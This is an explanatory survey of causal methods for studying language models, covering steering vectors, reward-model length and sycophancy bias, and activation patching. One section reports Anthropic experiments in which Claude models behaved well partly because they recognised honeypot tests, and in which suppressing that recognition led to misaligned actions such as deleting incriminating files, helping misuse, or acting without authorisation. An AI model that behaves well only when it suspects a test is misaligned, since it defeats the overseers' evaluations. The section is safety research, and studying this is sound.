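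A test with 200 simple science questions shows why the share of Chinese characters is not enough to judge success. Qwen 3.5-2B answered 92% correctly without steering. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese on 98% of the questions, and its accuracy fell to 80.5%, mostly because some answers were not in a valid format. With strong steering, it wrote Chinese every time, the best result by the language measure, but never gave a valid answer.

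### Removing China and adding Nigeria

Some experiments remove one thing and add another in the same run. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The study grouped features that became active together and found groups for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city".

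Removing the China group from Google's Gemma 2 2B and strengthening the Nigeria group made the model answer a question about China's language with "English". Such swaps worked 96% of the time for facts about countries. A successful swap can't show how much of the change came from removing one group and how much from strengthening the other.

Deng and colleagues also tried removal alone. When asked for the capital of China, the model normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China group removed, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. The China group was therefore necessary for the answer "Beijing", but not for answering with a capital city.

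### Many vectors with the same effect

A vector that makes a model more honest may not be how the model represents honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone can't show that it is, because many different vectors would have the same effect.

Their proof starts from a linear approximation. Let o be the model's logits for the possible next tokens. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of slopes that describes how each logit responds to a small change in each number of the activation. Steering then changes the output to about

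o + αJv.

If the output does not respond to a direction u, then Ju = 0 and J(v + u) = Jv, so adding u to the steering vector v does not change the output. The same is true of any multiple of u, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v.

In the toy model, we could add a third number, h₃, that later layers ignore. Adding (3, 0, 0) or (3, 0, 7) to (0, 0, 0) would then trigger the behaviour equally well. But the two vectors point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.39, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Nobody could tell from the steered outputs which vector the model "really" uses.

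Ablation can sometimes distinguish such vectors. If the activation is (3, 0, 0), removing the direction of (3, 0, 0) brings it to zero and stops the behaviour. Removing the direction of (3, 0, 7) lowers h₁ only to about 2.5, so the behaviour continues. Venkatesh and Kurapath extend their conclusion to every method that judges an intervention only by its outputs. Their extension seems too broad, because combining steering with ablation can rule out some candidates.

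### What the proof assumes

The proof is correct for the linear approximation, but it needs three assumptions to apply to a real model:

- Steering has to be weak enough for slopes to predict its effect. In the toy model at (0, 1), a tiny change in h₁ has no effect on max(h₁, h₂), so the first direction looks invisible. Adding 3 to h₁ still triggers the behaviour. This is the same gap between local sensitivity and a full change that affects influence functions.
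- There has to be a direction that the output ignores. A model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in its activations, so the output could in principle respond at least slightly to every direction.
- The same direction has to be invisible on every prompt. If the output depends only on h₁ for one prompt and only on h₂ for another, each prompt has an invisible direction, but no direction is invisible on both.

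To support the second assumption, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how many dimensions the activations vary in. At the layers they tested, they counted 57 to 63 dimensions out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. But changing the activations along a direction in which they hardly vary could still have a large effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions in which activations vary are the same as those that affect the output.

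### Five traits in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their claim on these two models with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They extracted a vector for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts, steered each model at its middle layer, and scored the outputs for the trait with automatic classifiers. They then added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector and steered again with the sum.

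They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and no trait was above 0.19. With 50 random vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.

Another test compared the usual steering vector with one from principal component analysis. The two vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25. These comparisons are between two steered models, so a small difference could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much.

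Other results fit less well with the idea that the vectors are equivalent. On prompts like those used to extract the vectors, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, which is possible, but the difference is far from negligible by their own threshold.

The logits are an even bigger problem for the claim. If the added vector were invisible, it would not move them at all. In fact, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved the logits by 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had:

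| Model and trait | Shift from steering | Further shift from the added vector | Shift from using a random vector instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 226.7 |
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 165.9 |

The third column is always smaller than the fourth, which Venkatesh and Kurapath take as support for equivalence. We would expect this pattern even if the added vector were fully visible, because replacing the steering vector with a random one both removes the first effect and adds a new one. If the two effects are unrelated, the size of the combined change is the square root of the sum of their squares. For formality in Qwen, √(43.7² + 40.9²) is about 60, close to the measured 57.8.

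The added vectors changed what the models were likely to write next, but usually not how formal or polite the text was. Many vectors have about the same effect on a trait score, which undermines the claim that any one of them "is" the trait. But the experiments don't show that the vectors are interchangeable in every other respect.

For practical control, steering can work well without a unique vector. A developer who wants more formal replies only needs a vector that makes replies more formal. But two vectors with the same formality score may have different side effects, so the developer has to check other behaviours too. Some vectors also have more effect than others of the same size. Srivastav compared two extraction methods in Qwen, using pushes of the same size. The vector from principal component analysis switched English to Chinese 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the vector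 from the average difference between prompts. A vector with a large invisible part, such as (3, 0, 7), would likewise have less effect for its size.

### Does Claude behave well because it notices the test?

AI developers test models with honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. The results are hard to interpret if the model notices the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes 100 such scenarios in which the model took no misaligned actions but stated in over 80% of cases that the situation looked like a test.

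To find out whether noticing the test affected the model's behavior, Anthropic steered the model away from internal representations related to being tested. It used 14 vectors, ten of which were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as a statement that a scenario is fictional and one that it is real. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features.

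All 14 vectors made the model mention being tested significantly less often. Some raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0 to as much as 8–9%, though with most vectors the rate was between 1% and 5% or stayed at 0. The random features had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and produced no misaligned actions. For comparison, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

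In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. After Anthropic suppressed one of the vectors, the model deleted the files. This suggests that the representation can affect the model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention a test.

The effect varied between sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, after suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
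|---|---|---|---|---|
| General honeypots (100) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

Suppressing some vectors had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, raising its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's on the general honeypots. Anthropic concluded that the model's improvement during training came partly from recognising tests and partly from other changes.

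### What the 8% means

The experiment supports the fairly narrow causal claim that, in some scenarios, subtracting these vectors was enough to turn good conduct into bad. Random features did not have this effect. They are a stricter control than the random directions in the language study because they tend to be active in real text. But Anthropic matched their size only to that of the ten feature vectors. The four vectors from contrasting prompts varied in length, so the control doesn't rule out the vectors' size as an explanation for their effects.

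The 8% is the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved under steering, which is a different counterfactual from the model simply not suspecting a test. The experiment subtracted a vector at every token, including tokens where the representation may not have been active, so it could push the model well past an ordinary lack of suspicion. Anthropic also chose the steering strength to make the effects as large as possible without badly degrading the output. Anthropic suggests that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, since the steered model deleted files without the deliberation that usually comes before such actions.

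A vector may also combine recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. The 8–9% is also the highest result among 14 vectors, and a result of 8 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

These problems could make 8% too high an estimate of misbehaviour in real use, but it could also be too low. Suppressing one vector may leave other signs of a test intact, as removing h₁ leaves h₂, and the model could then still recognise the test without mentioning it. The 8% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit.

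Anthropic also checked whether the features matter when nobody steers the model. It ran the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and looked at four of the features. Among runs in which the model did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted whether it would behave well only slightly better than chance. We would expect this if the model uses these features to a small extent. The result is only a correlation, but it comes from the model's normal behaviour, which steering alters.

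### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models, with different results. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that suppression again made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua guesses that changes in training had made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. A commenter on Hua's post cautions that steering could reduce mentions of tests by suppressing other traits, such as a willingness to say controversial things, while the model still recognises the test.

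For Claude Opus 4.6, suppression led to modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompt instructions. Anthropic's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users. Both interpretations fit the steering result, so to choose between them Anthropic would need to know how active the suppressed representations are during real attempts at misuse.

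Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a method that translates activations into text instead of suppressing them. Anthropic applied it mostly to conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some, the translations indicated that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and the model behaved well. In others, they indicated that the model had recognised a fake environment, but it took an unauthorised action anyway. If the translations are accurate, recognising a test is not always enough to make the model behave well.

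## Does a reward model reward length?

A model's behavior depends partly on the scores it received during training. These scores often come from a reward model, which developers train to score responses. They can also use its scores to choose among another model's outputs. To build a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train the reward model to give that response the higher score.

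A common complaint is that reward models reward length. This can mean at least four things:

- In some dataset, longer responses have higher scores on average.
- Lengthening a response raises its score.
- Shortening a long response lowers its score.
- A model trained on the scores writes longer responses because of them.

A list of scored responses is enough to check the first claim. The second and third require edited responses, and the fourth requires training runs.

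### Longer responses score higher, but padding can hurt

One of the first two claims can be true of a reward model while the other is false. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. They measured the correlation between a response's length and its score on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark for reward models. In a separate test, they gave the reward models pairs of answers to school maths questions, one correct and one incorrect, each about 180 words long, and recorded how often the correct answer scored higher. They then had a language model pad the correct answers to about 480 words and scored them again.

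| Reward model | Correlation of length and score | Correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

All five correlations are positive, but padding helped the correct answer only with DeBERTa. It hurt the correct answer with the other four models, which Fein and colleagues attribute to developers' efforts to train out length bias. The two tests use different kinds of text, which may explain part of the contrast. Longer benchmark responses may also be better.

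The padding test has a weakness too. A language model that pads an answer may also change the answer's tone or layout, or introduce a mistake, and the reward may change because of that rather than the added length.

### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a method that deals with both problems. Let R(y) be the score of response y, and let W be 1 if the response has some attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. The naive comparison is the average score of the responses with W = 1 minus the average for those with W = 0. If the short responses in the dataset also have more typos, this difference will include the effect of spelling as well as the effect of length.

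To define the causal effect, Reber and colleagues imagine two versions of each response that differ only in the attribute. Y(1) has it and Y(0) doesn't. They then distinguish three averages:

- The average treatment effect is the mean of R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) over all responses.
- The effect on the treated is the same mean over responses that already have the attribute. For length, it is how much long responses would lose if we shortened them.
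- The effect on the untreated is the mean over responses that lack the attribute. For length, it is how much short responses would gain if we lengthened them.

The last two can differ a lot. Suppose a score rises by one point between 100 and 200 words and is flat after that. Lengthening a 100-word response to 200 words raises its score by a point, while cutting a 400-word response to 300 doesn't change its score. If three quarters of the responses are long, the average treatment effect is 0.25, which doesn't match the effect for either group.

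Nobody has these perfect pairs, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing version. They told it to make an answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o changed other things anyway, and in particular it nearly always corrected typos. Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back again and to compare the two rewritten versions, leaving out the original:

- For a long response, the estimate is R(shortened, then lengthened) − R(shortened).
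- For a short response, it is R(lengthened) − R(lengthened, then shortened).

One of their examples is a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typos. The attribute being tested is the opening vowel, which should not affect the score. The original scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because neither has typos.

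The correction can also be large for length. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, four short and four long, with the scores of both rewrites. The long originals scored 0.014 higher on average than the short ones. The table gives the average effects of length estimated from one rewrite and from two.

| Comparison | Lengthening short answers | Shortening long answers |
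|---|---|---|
| Original and rewrite | gains 0.029 | loses 0.009 |
| Rewrite and second rewrite | gains 0.004 | loses 0.000 |

Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but one of them shows where the difference comes from. A roughly typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, the score fell only to 0.163. About three quarters of the apparent benefit of length remained after the shortening, so much of it may have come from tidier writing.

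Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o shortens the text by less than it lengthened it, in which case the double rewrite would measure the effect of a smaller change in length. "Longer" and "shorter" are relative instructions, and the shortened list still explains its first point in a full clause where the original used four words.

### When the unwanted edits cancel

Reber and colleagues proved that the double rewrite gives the right averages under two assumptions. The first is that unwanted edits don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it lengthens a response as when it shortens one, and a second rewrite must leave the same mix of unwanted features as a first. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts, one for the attribute and whatever the rewriter never changes, and one for the features it may change by accident. The second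 part then has the same expected value in both rewritten versions, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

The first assumption fails if lengthening tends to add headings and shortening tends to remove them, because a second rewrite can't cancel a change that occurs only in one direction. If headings are worth half a point and length is worth nothing, the double rewrite will give an estimate of half a point for length. Something similar happened when Reber and colleagues rewrote responses for sentiment. One response listed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do. GPT-4o made it more negative by changing the phrase to "unable to". The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. Besides being more negative, the first rewrite no longer answered the question.

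The second assumption fails if the features interact, for example if a reward model penalises typos more heavily in long responses. The double rewrite then measures the effect of length in tidied-up text, which may differ from its effect in the original responses.

Some attributes also have no clear opposite. When GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Length has a related ambiguity, since a response can grow through useful detail or through padding. A reward model could reasonably score these two interventions differently.

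### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues checked the method on data where they already knew the true effect. They took IMDB film reviews and added typos only to those that started with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel became more negative under the naive comparison and the single rewrite but stayed near zero under the double rewrite.

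In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, since the length of a review should hardly affect whether it counts as positive. They selected reviews so that the share of long ones rose in steps from 50% to 100% among the positive reviews and fell to zero among the negative ones. The naive estimate of length's effect changed greatly as these shares changed. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

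These results show that the cancellation works when the first assumption holds. Typos are an easy case because GPT-4o fixes them in both directions. The tests are weaker evidence about length in ordinary reward models, where lengthening and shortening may have different side effects.

For several leading reward models, the naive comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They tested one reward model that NCSOFT had built to correct biases in an earlier model, including length bias. Measured by the double rewrite, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

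Researchers still use dataset comparisons to test causal claims. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a reward model whose scores should be causally invariant to length. To test this, they grouped correct maths solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores, which had a standard deviation of only 0.03. But similar averages can mean either that length doesn't affect the scores or that the reward model penalises length just enough to offset the better quality of longer solutions. Finding out which is true would require editing the solutions.

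Another of their tests does use an intervention. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, so that it became a misleading sign of quality. They then tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase was equally common on both sides. Planting the phrase lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and their model's by 1.7.

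### Did length decide the comparison?

The probability of necessity is about an event, as in the drug lawsuit. Here the event could be that a long response beat its rival, and the probability would be the share of such wins that would have been losses if the long response had been shorter. An average change in score does not measure that share.

Suppose a reward model scores ten long responses 2 points above their rivals. If shortening them lowers each score by 1 point, the average effect of length is 1 point and the probability of necessity is 0, since all ten still win. If shortening instead lowers one score by 10 points and leaves the others unchanged, the average effect is again 1 point, but the probability of necessity is 1/10. If the original margins were 0.5 points instead of 2, the probability of necessity in the first case would be 1. To calculate the probability of necessity, we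 need to know the margins and how the effect varies between responses, which the average doesn't include.

Unlike the court in the lawsuit, developers can observe the same case both ways, by scoring a response with and without an edit. If the edit changes only what they intended, they can count the reversals. Even when a paper reports only averages, we can sometimes work out the minimum number of reversals. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correct maths answer won 81.2% of the time at normal length and 56.2% when padded, so padding turned a win into a loss on at least 25% of the questions.

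In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang and colleagues (2024) searched for small changes to a response that would reverse a reward model's preference between two responses. Reber and colleagues describe this example-by-example approach as complementary to their own. A reversal shows that the edited feature mattered in that comparison, but not how often it matters, because the researchers searched specifically for edits that cause reversals.

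Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply the same edits across a whole training set. For each pair, the margin m is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. They edit only the preferred response, using fixed rules that remove bold text and bullet points, cut repetition or tone down confident phrases, and then calculate the new margin m′. They record two numbers:

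- The margin change is |m − m′|.
- The flip indicator is 1 if m′ is below zero, and 0 otherwise.

If the preferred response was ahead and falls behind after the edit, the feature was necessary for its win. But the indicator is also 1 when the preferred response was behind before the edit, so nothing flipped. The margin change has no sign, so it can't show whether the reward model rewards or penalises the feature. The test also misses overdetermined wins, such as when a response's length and its bullet points would each be enough for it to win.

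Liu and colleagues use these numbers during training to give less weight to pairs whose result depends heavily on surface features. This raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter reward model on the hard section of the benchmark RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0%. When they calculated the numbers only once, before training, accuracy was 38.5%. The features a reward model relies on evidently change as it learns, so a test result from one stage of training may not apply to the next. Liu and colleagues did not use the improved reward models to train another model.

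### A shorter but more confident model

Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different language models when used for training. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the reward model InfoRM picked the better of two maths solutions 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. A language model trained on InfoRM's scores solved 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% after training on the ordinary model's scores.

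Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when developers correct a single bias. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, and subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected score = original score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They trained four models at each of three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the averages for λ = 0, which is no penalty, and λ = 8.

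| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The penalty had the intended effect on length, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

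Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that because the model could no longer gain from length, training pushed it towards another feature that the reward model scores highly. This is plausible given what Fein and colleagues found when they tested the same reward model on wrong answers to MMLU questions. In almost 98% of cases, it gave the answer a lower score if the answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedges also take up tokens, so dropping them both raises the reward model's score and reduces the length penalty.

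It is less clear that greater confidence explains the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter responses may also leave the model less room to work out an answer. Separating these explanations would require penalising length while holding confidence fixed.

The experiment also doesn't settle the fourth claim about length. The penalty would shorten responses even if length had no effect on the reward model's scores, so the drop from 204 to 170 tokens doesn't show that the original scores had been making responses longer. Testing that would require comparing training on the original scores with training on scores that had only the contribution of length removed.

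### Why a test on fixed data can miss the substitution

During training, developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(R/β), where R is the response's reward score, and rescales the total to 1. The size of the scores therefore matters, not just their ranking. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 points makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others, even if the ranking stays the same.

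A simplified version of Lamparth and colleagues' mathematical example shows how a bias can move from one feature to another. Suppose each response has a length, a confidence and a true quality, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting model. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward is the sum of only confidence and quality. If the features are jointly normal and β = 1, training raises each feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the features included in the reward.

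If the three features are unrelated in the model's own responses, training on the original score gives averages of 1, 1 and 1, and training on the corrected score gives 0, 1 and 1. Only length changes, as intended. Now suppose that the model's longer responses tend to be less confident, with a covariance of −0.5, and better, with a covariance of 0.5:

| Average after training | Original score | Corrected score |
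|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1 |
| True quality | 1.5 | 1 |

The correction removes the extra length just as completely, but confidence rises and quality falls. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases. Only the language model's habits differ, and a benchmark made of other models' responses contains no information about those habits.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on such a fixed dataset can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the dataset includes the true quality of each response. They recommend testing a correction by using it to train a model or select its best responses, then measuring several traits, including length, confidence and sycophancy. A bias could still move to a trait that nobody measured. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough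 to rule out a substitution.

Selecting responses takes less compute than the other test. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to an earlier correction that estimates how the score varies with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But those correlations pool responses to different prompts, whereas selection compares responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for all four recent reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. On maths questions, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

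Fein and colleagues had better results with directional ablation. Before the reward model calculated its score, they removed from its activations the direction that separates padded answers from normal ones. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the selected responses improved for four of the five reward models. On maths questions, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

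### Siding with the user

The same technique did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues added to each question a line in which the user suggests an answer. For questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, the user suggested a wrong answer, and they counted how often the reward model switched to it. For questions that it got wrong, they counted how often a correct suggestion helped. To correct the bias, they removed the direction that separates responses that agree with the user from those that disagree.

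| Reward model and questions | Gives in to a wrong suggestion | Accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

In the first row, the reward model accepted wrong suggestions less often (middle column), but it also stopped accepting most correct ones, so it had become less responsive to the user in general. In the last row, it accepted wrong suggestions more often than before and correct ones far less often. The direction seems to carry information about both which answer is right and what the user wants to hear, and Fein and colleagues could not remove one without damaging the other.

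These percentages describe the reward models' choices, and Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores. Length and sycophancy may also be linked in the responses a language model produces. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict online. Other readers had judged these people to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favour them. In their own training runs, however, the length penalty did not change how often the model gave in to users by a statistically significant amount.

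## Inside a reward model: contributions to the score and swapped activations

Editing a response can show that a feature changes a reward model's score, but not which parts of the model produce the change. To look for those parts, researchers can split the score into the amounts that each part adds, or they can swap one part's activation for its activation in another run and see how the score changes. The split takes seconds and the swaps take much longer, so researchers may be tempted to use the split to guess what the swaps would show.

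### From the last activation to one number

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which keeps a running total for each token. The total starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer then adds two lists to it, one from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and one from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately.

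An ordinary language model turns the final total into a logit for every possible next token. A standard reward model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, instead takes the final total at the last real token of the response and passes it through a linear layer to get a single number. If h is that total and w is a list of weights, the score is

r = w · h + b,

where the dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls h a "preference representation", since it contains everything about the prompt and response that can affect the score.

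Because h is a sum, the score is a sum too. For a model with L layers,

r = w · embedding + Σ (w · attentionₗ + w · MLPₗ) + b,

with the sum running over the layers. Suppose w = (2, 1) and b = 0, and that the embedding is (1, 0), an attention layer adds (0, 3) and an MLP adds (2, −1). Then h = (3, 2) and the score is 8, of which the embedding contributes 2, the attention layer 3 and the MLP 3.

These are direct contributions. If the MLP computed its (2, −1) from what the attention layer wrote, removing the attention layer would also change the MLP's contribution. The score might then fall by much more than 3, or not at all. Most models also rescale h to a standard size before applying the weights, so the split is exact only if we treat the scale as fixed.

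### "Nobel Peace" in both directions

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run. Researchers choose a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour they want to explain, and a similar corrupted prompt, which doesn't. They can then swap in either direction:

- Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour disappears, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it.
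- Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the behaviour appears, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. No other component affects the completion. The corrupted prompt is two random words.

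| Part swapped | Noising the clean run | Denoising the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Nobel" | "Prize" disappears | no effect |
| Embedding of "Peace" | "Prize" disappears | no effect |
| Attention head | "Prize" disappears | no effect |
| Neuron | "Prize" disappears | "Prize" appears |

Noising finds all four parts because the neuron needs both words, and corrupting any part takes one of them away. Denoising the attention head delivers "Nobel" to the neuron, but the other word is still random, so a researcher who used only denoising would miss the head. Denoising the neuron alone is enough because its clean activation already reflects both words. Noising would not have shown that.

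When either of two parts is enough by itself, the results are reversed. Noising one part changes nothing because the other is still clean, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. The two versions of the lost-records story differ in the same way.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this contrast to sort the connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model. They labelled a connection "AND" if only noising found it, "OR" if only denoising found it, and "ADDER" if both did. When they tested the labels by removing connections, removing one OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. The OR connections mostly linked parts that do the same job. The labels depend on the cut-off used in each search, so they chose cut-offs that made both searches find about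 the same number of connections.

How often this matters in large models is less certain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends both removing activations and injecting them, because removing one part at a time misses overdetermined causes. But Mueller points out that when parts have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one part still makes a measurable difference.

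The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" reveals which parts of the model process the landmark, while using an Italian version of the sentence reveals which parts process the language. A part that responds the same way to both prompts will seem irrelevant, even if the model could not answer without it.

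### Estimating a swap from a slope

Patching every part of a large model takes a separate run for each part. Attribution patching approximates the results with less compute by multiplying the slope of the output by the change in the activation. Influence functions also use local sensitivity to estimate the effect of a full change.

Suppose the output is a² and the swap changes a from 1 to 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimated effect is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a second term, half the curvature times the square of the change. Here it is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes the estimate exact. Dividing this term by the original estimate gives the paper's reliability score. A score near 1, as in this example, means the error may be as large as the estimate.

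In real networks, they found that the error comes mainly from how the later layers respond rather than from curvature in the part being swapped. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version of their correction that splits the swap into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested the uncorrected approximation on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π0.5, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.097, which is not statistically significant.

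If everything after a part is linear, the approximation is exact, and the effect of swapping the part equals the difference between its contributions in the two runs. A reward model's last MLP nearly meets this condition, since only the rescaling and the weighted sum come after it.

### Contributions and patching effects in two reward models

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared contributions with patching effects in two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each is built on a 32-layer Llama model, so it has 64 parts, counting each layer's attention and MLP separately. ArmoRM scores a response on 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt. Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 sets of weights, so the contributions for ArmoRM don't add up to its actual score.

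For a pair of responses to the same prompt, Nadaf took the preferred response as the clean run, replaced one part's activation with its activation from the rejected response, and measured the change in the score. These are noising tests, so they test whether a part is necessary. Nadaf then ranked the 64 parts by the size of their contribution and by the size of their patching effect, and correlated the two rankings.

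| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

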